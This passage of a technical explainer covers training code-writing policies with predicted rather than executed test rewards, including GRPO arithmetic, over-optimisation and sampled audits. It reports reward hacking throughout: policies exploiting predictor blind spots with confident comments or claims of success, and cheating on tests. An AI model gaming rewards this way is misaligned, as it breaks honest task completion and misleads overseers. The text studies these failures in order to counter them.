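| Unresolved | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.28 |

The third attempt solves the problem, but its reward is below the group's average of 1.43, so training makes the model less likely to produce it. With pass/fail rewards, all three successful attempts would have had an advantage of +0.58.

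The team tested the hybrid reward on a policy with the same architecture as the predictor, using 16 rollouts per problem. The next table shows the share of tasks that the trained policies solved in one attempt. SWE-bench Live contains recent bug reports, the two multilingual benchmarks cover several programming languages, and Terminal Bench consists of command-line tasks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
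|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 54.8% | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Prediction only | not stated | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Execution only | 51.8% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated predictor | not stated | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the hybrid's three-point lead is 15 of 500 problems. Some of that could be chance, but the hybrid also came first on the other four benchmarks. Prediction alone was about as good as execution, slightly ahead on three benchmarks and slightly behind on one. The Terminal Bench scores are consistent with 80 tasks, in which case prediction's lead there is a single task. On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained with predicted rewards improved faster early in training but then made less progress, which *SWE-RM* attributes to errors in the predictions.

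The policy in the last row, trained with the "poorly calibrated" predictor, solved roughly half to two thirds as many tasks as the one trained on execution. Poor calibration was only part of the problem with that predictor, which also had a lower AUC and had learned from just 5,000 attempts.

The results don't show where the hybrid's gain comes from. In groups with both resolved and unresolved attempts, the tests already provide a useful signal. The predictor contributes most when all 16 attempts have the same result, because execution alone then gives no update. If all 16 failed, the predictor may correctly identify the most promising attempt, or it may just add noise.

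### How small errors grow

When four attempts at a problem are all correct, execution gives them equal rewards and so produces no update, but a predictor rarely gives all four exactly the same score. Scores of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 have a standard deviation of 0.0071, so the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The first attempt is reinforced more strongly than a correct attempt in a group where half fail, even though the predictor scored all four almost equally.

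This can't happen with pass/fail rewards. If k of eight attempts pass, the standard deviation is:

√(k × (8 − k)) / 8

When rewards are pass or fail, the standard deviation in a group of eight programs ranges from 0.33 when one passes to 0.5 when four pass, so dividing by it multiplies differences in reward by two to three. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies recommendation systems, proves that this multiplier varies by at most a factor of 1.51 between groups of eight that contain both right and wrong answers. It can vary much more when rewards are fractional, and in the example above it is 141.

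With pass/fail rewards, the whole update also shrinks as the attempts become more alike. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the update's size is proportional to the same standard deviation, so it is largest when half the attempts pass and zero when all pass or all fail. Problems that the policy has mastered therefore drop out of training, but a predictor that gives their attempts slightly unequal scores keeps them in at full strength.

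More groups can be affected as the policy improves. *PAPO* (2026) describes a run with right-or-wrong rewards in which the share of samples that gave no update rose from about 40% to 69%. With predicted rewards, nearly all of those samples would have changed the policy.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains the effect by treating each reward as a true value plus random noise:

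variance of rewards = variance of true values + variance of noise

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. In a group where half the attempts are correct, the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, so noise makes up only 1% of the variance. If all the attempts are correct, noise makes up all of the variance. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages in both groups have the same average size.

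Leaving out the division keeps small differences small. The advantages in the first example become +0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01, compared with ±0.5 when half the attempts pass and the rewards are 0 and 1. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, removing the division raised an 8B chat model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% when the reward model had learned from pairs. Removing it made little difference for mathematics with rewards of 0 and 1. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation and calls the inflated differences an "illusory advantage".

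Giving the predictor less weight is not a reliable solution. If all the attempts in a group fail, the hybrid reward is s for each finished one. Replacing s with 0.1 × s makes both the differences and the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the advantages stay the same. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) studied language-model agents that performed simulated household tasks and got a small bonus for correctly predicting what they would see next. Training collapsed at bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, but removing only the division by the standard deviation restored normal performance. These agents predicted observations rather than test results, but the arithmetic is the same.

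Small differences in score can be meaningful. Among four failed programs, one may need only a minor correction, and a good predictor will score it higher. Scoring programs by the share of tests they pass can also identify such a program, but it gives them all the same score when they all pass. This may be why that method matched or beat CodeScaler in some of the experiments.

CodeScaler and SWE-RM both improved policies even though their training divided by the standard deviation, so the inflated differences don't always ruin a run. Zhu and colleagues kept GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which some recent systems omit, because they found it made training with a reward model more stable. The SWE-RM team omitted the penalty, but their most successful run still used test results to separate the resolved attempts from the rest.

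## Why do rankings get worse during training?

Rankings get worse mainly because the policy changes while the predictor stays the same. Training removes the mistakes that the predictor catches and leaves those it misses, so the programs become harder to judge. Random errors in the predictor's judgments do little harm beyond slowing training. Its errors are dangerous when they depend on something the policy can change, such as the length or style of its code.

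### When errors are harmless

Suppose a predictor passes every correct program with probability t and every incorrect one with probability f, whatever else the code looks like. If a share q of the policy's programs is correct, the average predicted reward is:

t × q + f × (1 − q) = f + (t − f) × q

If a predictor passes 80% of correct programs (t = 0.8) and 40% of wrong ones (f = 0.4), a policy that is right 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.52, and one that is right half the time gets 0.60. The more accurate policy gets a higher average reward whenever t is greater than f, even if the predictor passes many wrong programs.

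A single comparison can still rank two programs incorrectly. A correct program scores higher than an incorrect one with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, scores lower with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and otherwise ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.70. The AUC of a yes-or-no predictor is (1 + t − f) / 2, so it is above 0.5 exactly when t exceeds f.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calculates that in GRPO, the advantage of a correct program exceeds that of an incorrect one by (t − f) / σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Training therefore makes correct programs more likely if t > f and less likely if t < f. In this theory, the amount of noise affects only the speed of the change.

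This was tested on Python problems by running the real tests and then flipping the results at random. The policy, a 3B model, solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows its success rate after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

| t | f | t − f | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
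| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The policy improved clearly when t exceeded f, hardly changed when they were equal, and collapsed when f was slightly larger. The two rows with t − f = 0.3 suggest that passing wrong programs harms the policy more than failing correct ones.

The noisy runs had not caught up with the clean run by the end, so slower learning still produces a worse policy when the number of steps is fixed. In theory, even longer training would not close the gap if the policy is penalized for drifting from its starting point, as it was when Zhu and colleagues trained with CodeScaler. Noise weakens the reward, so the penalty stops the policy at a lower success rate.

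Random errors also harm training more when they affect individual rollouts than when they affect whole groups. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8B policy on MBPP and measured the average share of real tests its programs passed. Without noise, the best score was 0.900. Inverting every result in 10% of groups reverses the advantages in those groups, which shrinks the average update to 80% of its normal size, and the best score fell to 0.891. Inverting 10% of individual results instead lowered it to 0.864. A predictor's mistakes are usually more like the second case, because it misjudges some programs in a group and not others.

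### When errors depend on style

The threshold is no longer a guarantee when f differs between kinds of wrong program. Suppose a predictor passes 90% of correct programs, 95% of wrong programs with long, confident comments, and 20% of other wrong programs. At first, only 5% of the policy's wrong programs have such comments. The table shows what happens as that share grows.

| Wrong programs with long comments | f | t − f | AUC |
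|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.48 |

The predictor is the same in every row. Before training, its AUC of 0.83 looks good because the error is rare and hardly affects it. But a wrong program with long comments gets a higher reward on average than a correct program, so training encourages the policy to write more of them. The incentive is strongest on problems that the policy can't solve, where adding comments is the only way to increase the reward.

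In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) created errors of this kind on purpose. They trained policies to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker that also accepted any answer containing a certain word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that the success rate was 85.6% with an accurate checker. When the word was a polite opening, the policy learned to start with it but usually still did the arithmetic, and its success rate levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was the name of a programming language, the policy began to write code with invented output, and its success rate fell to 0.6%.

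The outcome depended largely on how often the untrained policy already used the wording and whether answers with that wording tended to be right. Wording that went with wrong answers led to collapse if it was frequent and usually faded away if it was rare.

The checker's error rate before training poorly predicted the quality of the trained policy. In another experiment, one checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number, and another accepted them only on one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced a worse policy, probably because it rewarded answers that were consistently too high or too low.

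Rejecting correct answers did less harm, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. In that case, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual. A policy can learn to avoid a feature that the checker wrongly penalises, and its answers must still be correct to earn a reward.

These were arithmetic problems with artificial errors. Gupta and Joshi surveyed the wider literature and also concluded that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. But most of the tasks in their survey are mathematical, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so the evidence on code is thinner.

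### Why an old correlation goes out of date

A predictor's ranking can get worse even if the policy's programs never take on a new style. Suppose the policy writes 100 programs, 40 correct and 60 wrong. The predictor passes 90% of the correct ones, fails 48 of the wrong ones and passes the other 12, so f is 0.2 and the AUC is 0.85. Training then reduces the wrong programs that the predictor catches from 48 to 12 in every 100, while the 12 that it passes remain. Now 76 programs are correct and 24 are wrong, so f has risen to 0.5 and the AUC has fallen to 0.70.

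The policy has become much better in this example even though the AUC fell, so a falling AUC does not prove that training is failing. However, the predictor is now less useful for further training. Half of the remaining wrong programs get as much reward as correct ones, so more training with the same predictor is unlikely to remove them.

A policy can also start to write code unlike the predictor's training data. Correlations measured before this distribution shift describe only the older programs. Both RM-RF and the run-time predictor that Pan and colleagues trained did worse on code from models whose output was not in their training data.

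Stronger models can also make more convincing mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers, but only 17% of a strong model's. The same judge also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter, so these errors were concentrated on the problems where a policy had the most to learn. The experiment compared separate models, but a single policy's mistakes would probably also become harder to detect as it improves during training. Few researchers have measured this directly.

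### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation begins when the predicted reward keeps rising while real performance stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it for general instructions, before anyone trained policies on predicted test results. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers treated the scores of a reward model with six billion parameters as the true reward. This model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised answers against a small model and scored them with the large one.

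They measured how far the policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different its outputs are from those of the starting policy. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true gain followed two formulas:

best-of-N selection: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the initial benefit and β describes the damage from the smaller model's errors. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the first formula, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, then falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and to zero at d = 4.

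For best-of-N selection, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1) / N. Choosing from eight candidates gives a d of only 1.1, and reaching the peak in this example would take about 150 candidates. A selection test with eight candidates would therefore show a sizable gain but not the decline. Reinforcement learning moves the policy further with every step, although it needs a larger divergence than selection does for the same effect.

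Random noise can't explain a decline. If a predictor's errors are independent of real quality and both follow a normal distribution, selecting for high scores gives:

real gain = predicted gain × variance of real quality / (variance of real quality + variance of errors)

With equal variances, the real gain is half the predicted gain, but it never turns negative. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw real scores fall, so some errors must have been of another kind, such as ones that grow as answers become more unusual.

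More training data for the predictor delays the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a formula for the largest gain that M labelled comparisons can support:

largest gain ∝ √(the smaller of K and ln M)

K is the permitted KL divergence, and M is the number of training pairs. Raising K above ln M brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. CodeScaler learned from 52,574 pairs, so ln M is 10.9. Ten times as many pairs would raise ln M to 13.2 and increase the largest gain by only 10%.

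The formula fitted the researchers' experiments well, with up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to prompts that included code and mathematics. However, they selected the best of N answers or directly raised the probability of high-scoring ones instead of training policies with reinforcement learning. The formula also assumes that the pairs of answers are chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a predictor that keeps learning from the policy's latest programs.

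Plesner and colleagues provide the clearest measurement on code. They replaced the sandbox with a general language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test. The table shows the share of real tests that the 8B policy's programs passed on 90 validation problems.

| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
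| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Predictions by a 30B model | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Predictions by a 4B model | 0.704 | 0.652 |

With the 4B judge, real performance peaked around step 39 and then fell, while the scores the judge gave on the training problems kept rising. Both judges correctly classified more than 90% of the passing programs, but the 4B judge also classified more failing programs as passing. With the 30B judge, final performance was within two points of that achieved by training on real tests.

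Each judge had only one training run, and the predicted rewards and the real scores come from different problems. The comparison doesn't show which features of the code the 4B judge overrated. But the results match the pattern from 2022, and the gap between the two judges suggests that a better predictor can delay the decline until after a run ends. CodeScaler's 650-step run, which showed no decline, gives this some support.

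### Reading the agent's own account

When a policy repairs software, the predictor often receives more than the patch. It may receive the whole record of the attempt, including the agent's stated thoughts, its commands and their output. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by training 14B predictors on different parts of the record to predict whether an attempt had succeeded. It then used them to choose among 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified.

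| Predictor's input | Accuracy | Problems solved after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch and record, probably without the thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The label of the middle row is ambiguous in the paper, but "without the thoughts" is the most likely reading.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the predictor relied on cues such as the agent's thoughts more than on the final patch. As further evidence, they show an incorrect attempt that the predictor accepted. The two passages it weighted most heavily were the agent's statements that the fix worked.

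The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Removing the whole record lowered the score by 5.2 points, but removing only the thoughts seems to have lowered it by 1.4. Most of the loss may therefore come from removing the commands and their output, which can be good evidence if the agent ran tests. The table also has no predictor without the patch, so it can't show whether the patch or the record mattered more.

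In reinforcement learning, it is risky for a reward model to rely even modestly on the agent's thoughts, because claiming success is much easier for the agent than repairing the program. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) therefore ignores the agent's record and scores only the final patch. This removes one way to earn an undeserved reward, but it also discards any real evidence in the record.

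In the R2E-Gym experiment, selecting among 26 attempts by generated tests alone solved 43.7% of the problems, about the same as selecting by the predictor alone. Combining the two solved 51.0%, so tests and predictors seem to make different mistakes. At least one attempt was correct for 64.4% of the problems, so the combination closed about a third of the gap between either method alone and perfect selection.

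### What the source code does not show

Some failures can't be predicted from the code alone, because they depend on facts that aren't in it:

- **Installed versions.** The name `np.float` worked in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, until version 1.24 removed it. The same line runs on one machine and crashes on another.
- **Hidden inputs.** Rollout 1 from the first section passes all four of its tests. For the input 9,999,999,999,999,999, however, it returns 10,000,000,200,000,001 instead of 10,000,000,000,000,000, because Python rounds the square root up to a whole number. Whether a sandbox counts the program as correct depends on whether the tests include such an input.
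- **Timing.** A program that needs about ten seconds may meet a ten-second limit on an idle machine and miss it on a busy one.
- **Concurrency.** Two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0. The result is usually 2, but it is 1 if both read the counter before either has written to it.
- **Hardware.** Python gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from an ordinary one, which can be enough to fail an exact comparison.

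A longer prompt can list the installed packages, which RM-RF's prompt leaves out, and the test inputs. Timing and concurrency are harder to account for because two real runs of the same program can give different results, so the best possible prediction is a probability.

These failures may account for a growing share of a predictor's errors as training proceeds, because the policy learns to avoid the mistakes a predictor can detect but still makes those that no predictor, however large, could detect.

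Prediction also has a theoretical limit. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If a perfect predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, then loops forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "loops". Either prediction would be wrong. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, including whether a program is correct for all inputs.

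This is less of a problem for rewards, because a sandbox with a ten-second limit always gets an answer, and a predictor given enough time could find the same answer by simulating every step. The practical obstacle is speed. A processor can carry out billions of operations in ten seconds, and a single forward pass has no general way to find their result without carrying them out.

### Tests make mistakes too

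Defenders of prediction can correctly reply that tests also accept wrong programs and that policies learn to cheat on them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied policies that could earn a test-based reward by cheating. At about the time the cheating began, the true reward stopped rising in two models and fell in two others. On a separate set of harder programming problems, cheating accounted for up to 14% of one trained model's apparent successes.

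Tests written by language models are particularly unreliable. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference fix. For most problems in *R2E-Gym*, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests distinguished the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones. For a few, up to 10% passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

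A predictor can sometimes catch flaws that tests miss. Raghavendra and colleagues had a language model study each repository, write a list of criteria for the fix, and grade patches against it without running them. For patches that passed the real tests but scored poorly on the list, a second language model judged 54% of the criticisms useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. It judged the other 46% unhelpful, for example because they required one particular solution.

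For training, it matters more whether a policy can gain more and more reward from an error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested this for ordinary weak tests. One group of policies trained on the original MBPP tests, about three per problem, and another on roughly 100 additional tests per problem. Everything else was the same, with five 400-step runs of a 1.5B model.

The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, but on new problems the policies trained with the stronger tests were only 0.20 points better (upper confidence limit 0.75). About half of the rewarded programs that the stronger tests rejected were actually wrong. Their share didn't grow during training, and the untrained model had already produced the same wrong outputs. The policies therefore showed no sign of learning to make more of the mistakes that the weak tests accept. Larger models or longer runs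 could behave differently.

The contrast with the 4B judge is large, although the two experiments used different policies and measures. One reason may be that a wrong program has to return the correct output for the tested inputs to pass a weak test honestly, so most ways of earning the reward also bring the program closer to being correct. But a predictor can score a program wrongly because of features that don't affect what the program does, and changing those features is usually easier than solving the problem.

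Errors in the tests are also easier to correct than errors in a predictor. Once someone adds the missing −5 test to the worked example, rollout 4 fails every time. Correcting a predictor takes new labels and more training, and it may still accept the next variant. Engineers can largely prevent cheating by test tampering, because the sandbox can keep the test files out of the policy's reach. They can't protect a predictor this way, because its input is the text that the policy writes.

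## How can prediction and execution be combined?

A training system can run every rollout and use the predictor to refine the reward, or it can run some rollouts and rely on predictions for the rest. Refining the reward has produced better policies but saves no sandbox time within a training step. Running only a sample saves time, and a simple correction removes the predictor's errors on average but makes the updates noisier. Both approaches can help because tests and predictors make different mistakes, as R2E-Gym showed with its combined verifier.

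### Weighting the predictor by its agreement with the tests

ExecuCritic, the system that Cao and He built, trains a policy and a predictor at the same time, as two small sets of added weights on one frozen model. For each prompt, the policy writes eight programs and the sandbox runs all of them. The predictor reads each program, writes a short diagnosis and ends with a verdict. The probability it gives to "pass" is its score. The policy then learns from this advantage:

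combined advantage = A + 0.5 × ρ × S

A is the usual GRPO advantage, computed from the real results, and S is the same formula applied to the predicted scores. The weight ρ is the rank correlation between results and scores within the group. For the four rollouts in the first section's example, the Spearman correlation is 0.89, so S is multiplied by 0.45.

| Rollout | Real result | A | Predicted score | S | Combined advantage |
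|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 0.9 | +1.30 | +1.58 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.2 | −1.30 | −1.58 |
| 3 | 1 | +1 | 0.7 | +0.56 | +1.25 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.56 | −1.25 |

Training now discourages rollout 4, which is missing only one case, less than rollout 2, which uses the wrong method. Training on test results alone would discourage both equally.

If the correlation is near zero, the predictor has almost no influence. If it is negative, the extra term reverses direction. Suppose the predictor gets everything backwards and scores the four programs 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. Every S changes sign, but so does ρ, so the combined advantages are the same as in the table. The policy therefore gains nothing by writing wrong programs that the predictor overrates.

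The reversal is harder to justify among the correct programs, where rollout 1 now gets more credit than rollout 3 because the predictor scored it lower. With only eight programs, a negative correlation may be due to chance, and it is weak evidence that the predictor also ranks the correct programs backwards. Setting negative correlations to zero would avoid the reversal, but Cao and He did not test this.

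With eight rollouts and a weight of 0.5, a failing program can never get a higher advantage than a passing one. The real results put their advantages at least 2 apart, and the predictor's term can reduce that gap by at most 2 × |ρ|. But a correct program can still get a negative advantage. Suppose seven of eight programs pass, and the predictor scores six of them 0.9 but gives the seventh 0.1, the same as the failure. The correlation ρ is then 0.65, and the seventh program's advantage falls from +0.38 to −0.19.

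When all eight programs pass, or all fail, the real results don't rank them, so ρ is undefined and A is zero. Cao and He don't say how their code handles this case. If it sets ρ to zero, these groups drop out of training, as they do with execution alone. That keeps meaningless score differences out of the update, but it also prevents the predictor's scores from being used to favor the most promising of eight failures. SWE-RM's hybrid reward does use the predictor in that case.

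### What ExecuCritic gained and saved

After each batch, the system also trains the predictor on the new programs and their results. The predictor learns to predict whether a program passes, to score passing programs at least 0.2 above failing ones from the same group, and to name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a wrong import. The table shows the share of problems solved with Qwen3-8B, averaged over six programming benchmarks, and the share of the 300 bug reports in SWE-bench Lite that were fixed.

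| Version | Programming | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Execution rewards alone | 44.9% | 14.6% |
| No predicted score in the advantage | 45.2% | 15.0% |
| Predicted score without the weighting (ρ always 1) | 46.0% | 15.8% |
| Predictor trained first, then the policy | 46.2% | 15.9% |
| Full system, one round of attempts per problem | 46.9% | 16.8% |
| Full system, up to three rounds | 48.3% | 18.3% |

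The weighting matters more than the predicted score. Adding the score without the weighting brought the average to 46.0%, and the weighting raised it by another 2.3 points. But part of the 3.4-point lead over execution alone comes from how the trained system attempts a problem. It writes eight candidates and runs the three that the predictor ranks highest. If all three fail, it tries again with the predictor's diagnosis in the prompt. Limiting it to one round lowered the average by 1.4 points.

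Training with ExecuCritic still executes every rollout but needs fewer of them. It reached the final accuracy of execution-only training after about 240 of 400 steps, with groups of eight rollouts instead of 16. If both runs used the same number of prompts per step, it needed 30% as many sandbox runs. Once the system was trained, ranking candidates before running them cut sandbox calls per solved repository task from 18.6 to 10.7. The settings allow at most nine runs per task, so this figure presumably includes runs on tasks that stayed unsolved. Cao and He report steps and sandbox calls but no training times. The saving in hours could be much smaller than the saving in runs, because the predictor writes a diagnosis before each verdict, which takes much longer than a single forward pass.

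The Spearman correlation of 0.71 reported for the trained predictor should be treated with caution. It doesn't fit the AUC reported beside it (see the section on rank correlations), and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. The validation programs also come from four benchmarks, ranging from short exercises to repository repair. If the correlation was pooled over all of them, it would be a poor guide to the typical ρ within one group, which controls the update.

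### Running a random share and correcting the rest

To save sandbox time within a step, the system has to leave some rollouts unexecuted. Suppose it runs each rollout with probability q and calculates the reward like this:

estimate = prediction + (executed / q) × (real result − prediction)

"Executed" is 1 if the sandbox ran the program and 0 if it didn't. An unexecuted program keeps its predicted score. For an executed program, the formula adds the predictor's error to the predicted score, multiplying the error by 1/q to account for similar programs that the sandbox didn't run.

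Rollout 4 fails, but the predictor gives it 0.4. With q = 0.25, its reward is 0.4 three times out of four. The rest of the time it is 0.4 + 4 × (0 − 0.4) = −1.2. The average is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0, which is the real result. This works for any prediction, however bad, because the predicted score cancels out:

(1 − q) × prediction + q × (prediction + (real result − prediction) / q) = real result

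The estimate is therefore unbiased, but it gets noisier as q falls:

variance = (1/q − 1) × (real result − prediction)²

| Share executed | Reward if not executed | Reward if executed | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 5% | 0.4 | −7.6 | 0 | 1.74 |

When half the programs in a group pass, the real rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so at 10% the noise is more than twice as large as the differences training should learn from. The noise shrinks in proportion to the predictor's error. If the predictor had given rollout 4 a score of 0.1, the noise at 10% would have a standard deviation of 0.30. The formula also needs predictions on the same scale as the real rewards. A score learned from pairs can be 8 for a program whose real reward is 1, which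 would produce very large corrections.

Statisticians developed this method to estimate averages when labels are hard to obtain. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to combine a small labelled sample with many predictions and still get valid confidence intervals, without assuming anything about the predictor. The formula above applies the one in *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) to a single program. In reinforcement learning, the same idea is called doubly robust estimation.

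No published training run on code appears to have applied this correction to a learned predictor of test results. The nearest case is in arithmetic, where *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) fine-tuned a language model against a reward model with exploitable errors. Training on the reward model alone lowered accuracy from 0.82 to 0.32. Verifying a random 5% of the answers and correcting the rewards raised it to 0.98, the same accuracy as verifying every answer gave. This shows that a small random sample can be enough to stop over-optimisation, although checking a sum is much easier than testing a program.

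### Why GRPO breaks the correction

The correction stays unbiased when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, but not when it divides by the standard deviation, because the corrected rewards also change the standard deviation.

For example, suppose a correct program has a predicted score of 0.6, a wrong program has a predicted score of 0.8, and the system runs each with a probability of 10%. If it runs neither, which happens 81% of the time, the wrong program has the higher reward. If it runs at least one, the correction is large enough to put the correct program ahead. After subtracting the mean, the correct program's average advantage is +0.5, the same as if both programs were always run. But dividing by the standard deviation turns any two unequal rewards into +1 and −1, however far apart they are. The correct program then gets −1 in 81% of cases and +1 in 19%, an average of −0.62, so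 training makes it less likely.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that, in a group of any size, the penalised rollout's advantage has a fixed limit however large the correction is, and that all the other rollouts, including wrong ones that nobody checked, get nearly the same positive advantage. In their experiments, they trained a 3B policy on Countdown-Code, where a quick check accepts some answers that don't solve the task, and ran a stricter check on 28% of the accepted answers. Undeserved passes fell below 1% of rollouts when they applied the correction without the division, but stayed at 19% when they kept the division.

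A system that wants to keep the division can correct the advantages instead of the rewards. It picks whole groups at random, runs every program in them, and calculates each program's advantage twice, from the predictions and from the real results:

advantage = predicted advantage + (executed / q) × (real advantage − predicted advantage)

In the two-program example with q = 0.1, the correct program gets −1 nine times out of ten and −1 + 10 × 2 = +19 once, which averages to the correct reward of +1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) instead leaves the rewards unchanged and corrects the GRPO update. It uses the randomly checked answers to estimate which direction of change would make wrongly accepted answers more common, then subtracts that direction from the update.

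Corrections that are right on average can still produce a weaker policy. In experiments on Countdown-Code, correcting individual rewards and correcting group advantages both removed most undeserved passes, but the trained policies solved 6–12 percentage points fewer new problems than a policy trained with about the same number of targeted checks. A policy trained with every accepted answer checked came within about two points of the targeted one. Since both corrections aim at the same average update as full checking, Li and colleagues attribute the gap to noise and to how the random checks were spread across groups.

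### Which rollouts are worth running?

The targeted method runs the strict check on whole groups, starting with those in which the fewest rollouts passed the less strict one. An undeserved pass does the most damage in these groups because each pass gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts pass. In a group of 16, a single passing rollout gets an advantage of 3.75, but if 12 pass, each gets only 0.56. Targeting also found more errors per check, and 55–63% of the early checks caught a wrong program, compared with 44–46% when groups were checked in random order.

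The table shows results for a 4B policy on LeetCode problems. At the start, about a quarter of its rollouts passed undeservedly. Each method with checks examined a third of the accepted programs and gave the same penalty to those it caught.

| Accepted programs checked | Undeserved passes in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Individual programs at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% |
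| Whole groups, fewest passes first | Near zero |

The random methods in this table did not multiply the penalty by 1/q, so they aren't the unbiased correction. They show how little an ordinary spot check achieves when the other two thirds of the undeserved rewards stay in place. The size of the penalty mattered too. The penalty put a caught program as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above one. In a separate test with eight groups checked per step, treating caught programs as ordinary failures left undeserved passes at 46%.

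These runs lasted only 40 steps and used a weak, low-compute check rather than a learned predictor. The reasoning should still apply to a predictor with a cut-off for predicted passes. If it predicts that one program in a group will pass, that program should go to the sandbox first.

Another option is to run only the top-ranked programs in each group. The previous section showed that overrated wrong programs do more harm than underrated correct ones, and the overrated ones are near the top. Running the top three of eight and keeping the predicted scores for the rest saves 62.5% of the runs and catches many of the worst errors. But a correct program near the bottom never runs, and no correction can make up for that because its chance of being run is zero. The system can avoid this problem by always running the top three and running each of the others with a probability of, say, 10%. The estimate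 remains unbiased as long as every program has a nonzero probability of being run and the formula uses that probability.

Zrnic and Candès recommend collecting labels where the predictor is unsure. For a pass probability p, they measure uncertainty as twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. Scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 then have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With an average budget of one run for all four programs, each would run with a probability in proportion to this uncertainty, giving 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. On data from opinion research, census analysis and proteomics, methods of this kind saved 80% or more of the labels in some cases.

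Unlike survey respondents, a policy adapts to the predictor. Suppose it learns to write wrong programs that the predictor scores at 0.99. Their uncertainty is 0.02, so the same budget rule might run only about 1 in 100 of them, applying a correction of −99 to each one it runs. The estimate is still unbiased, but the policy could collect a reward of 0.99 for many steps before the first correction. Running each program with a probability of at least 10% would shrink the correction to −9.9 and bring it much sooner.

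A system can also save runs without a predictor. The method in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) checks the first few rollouts for a prompt and abandons the prompt if they suggest that all attempts will pass or all will fail. It uses the remaining rollouts on other prompts, where they are more likely to provide a useful training signal.

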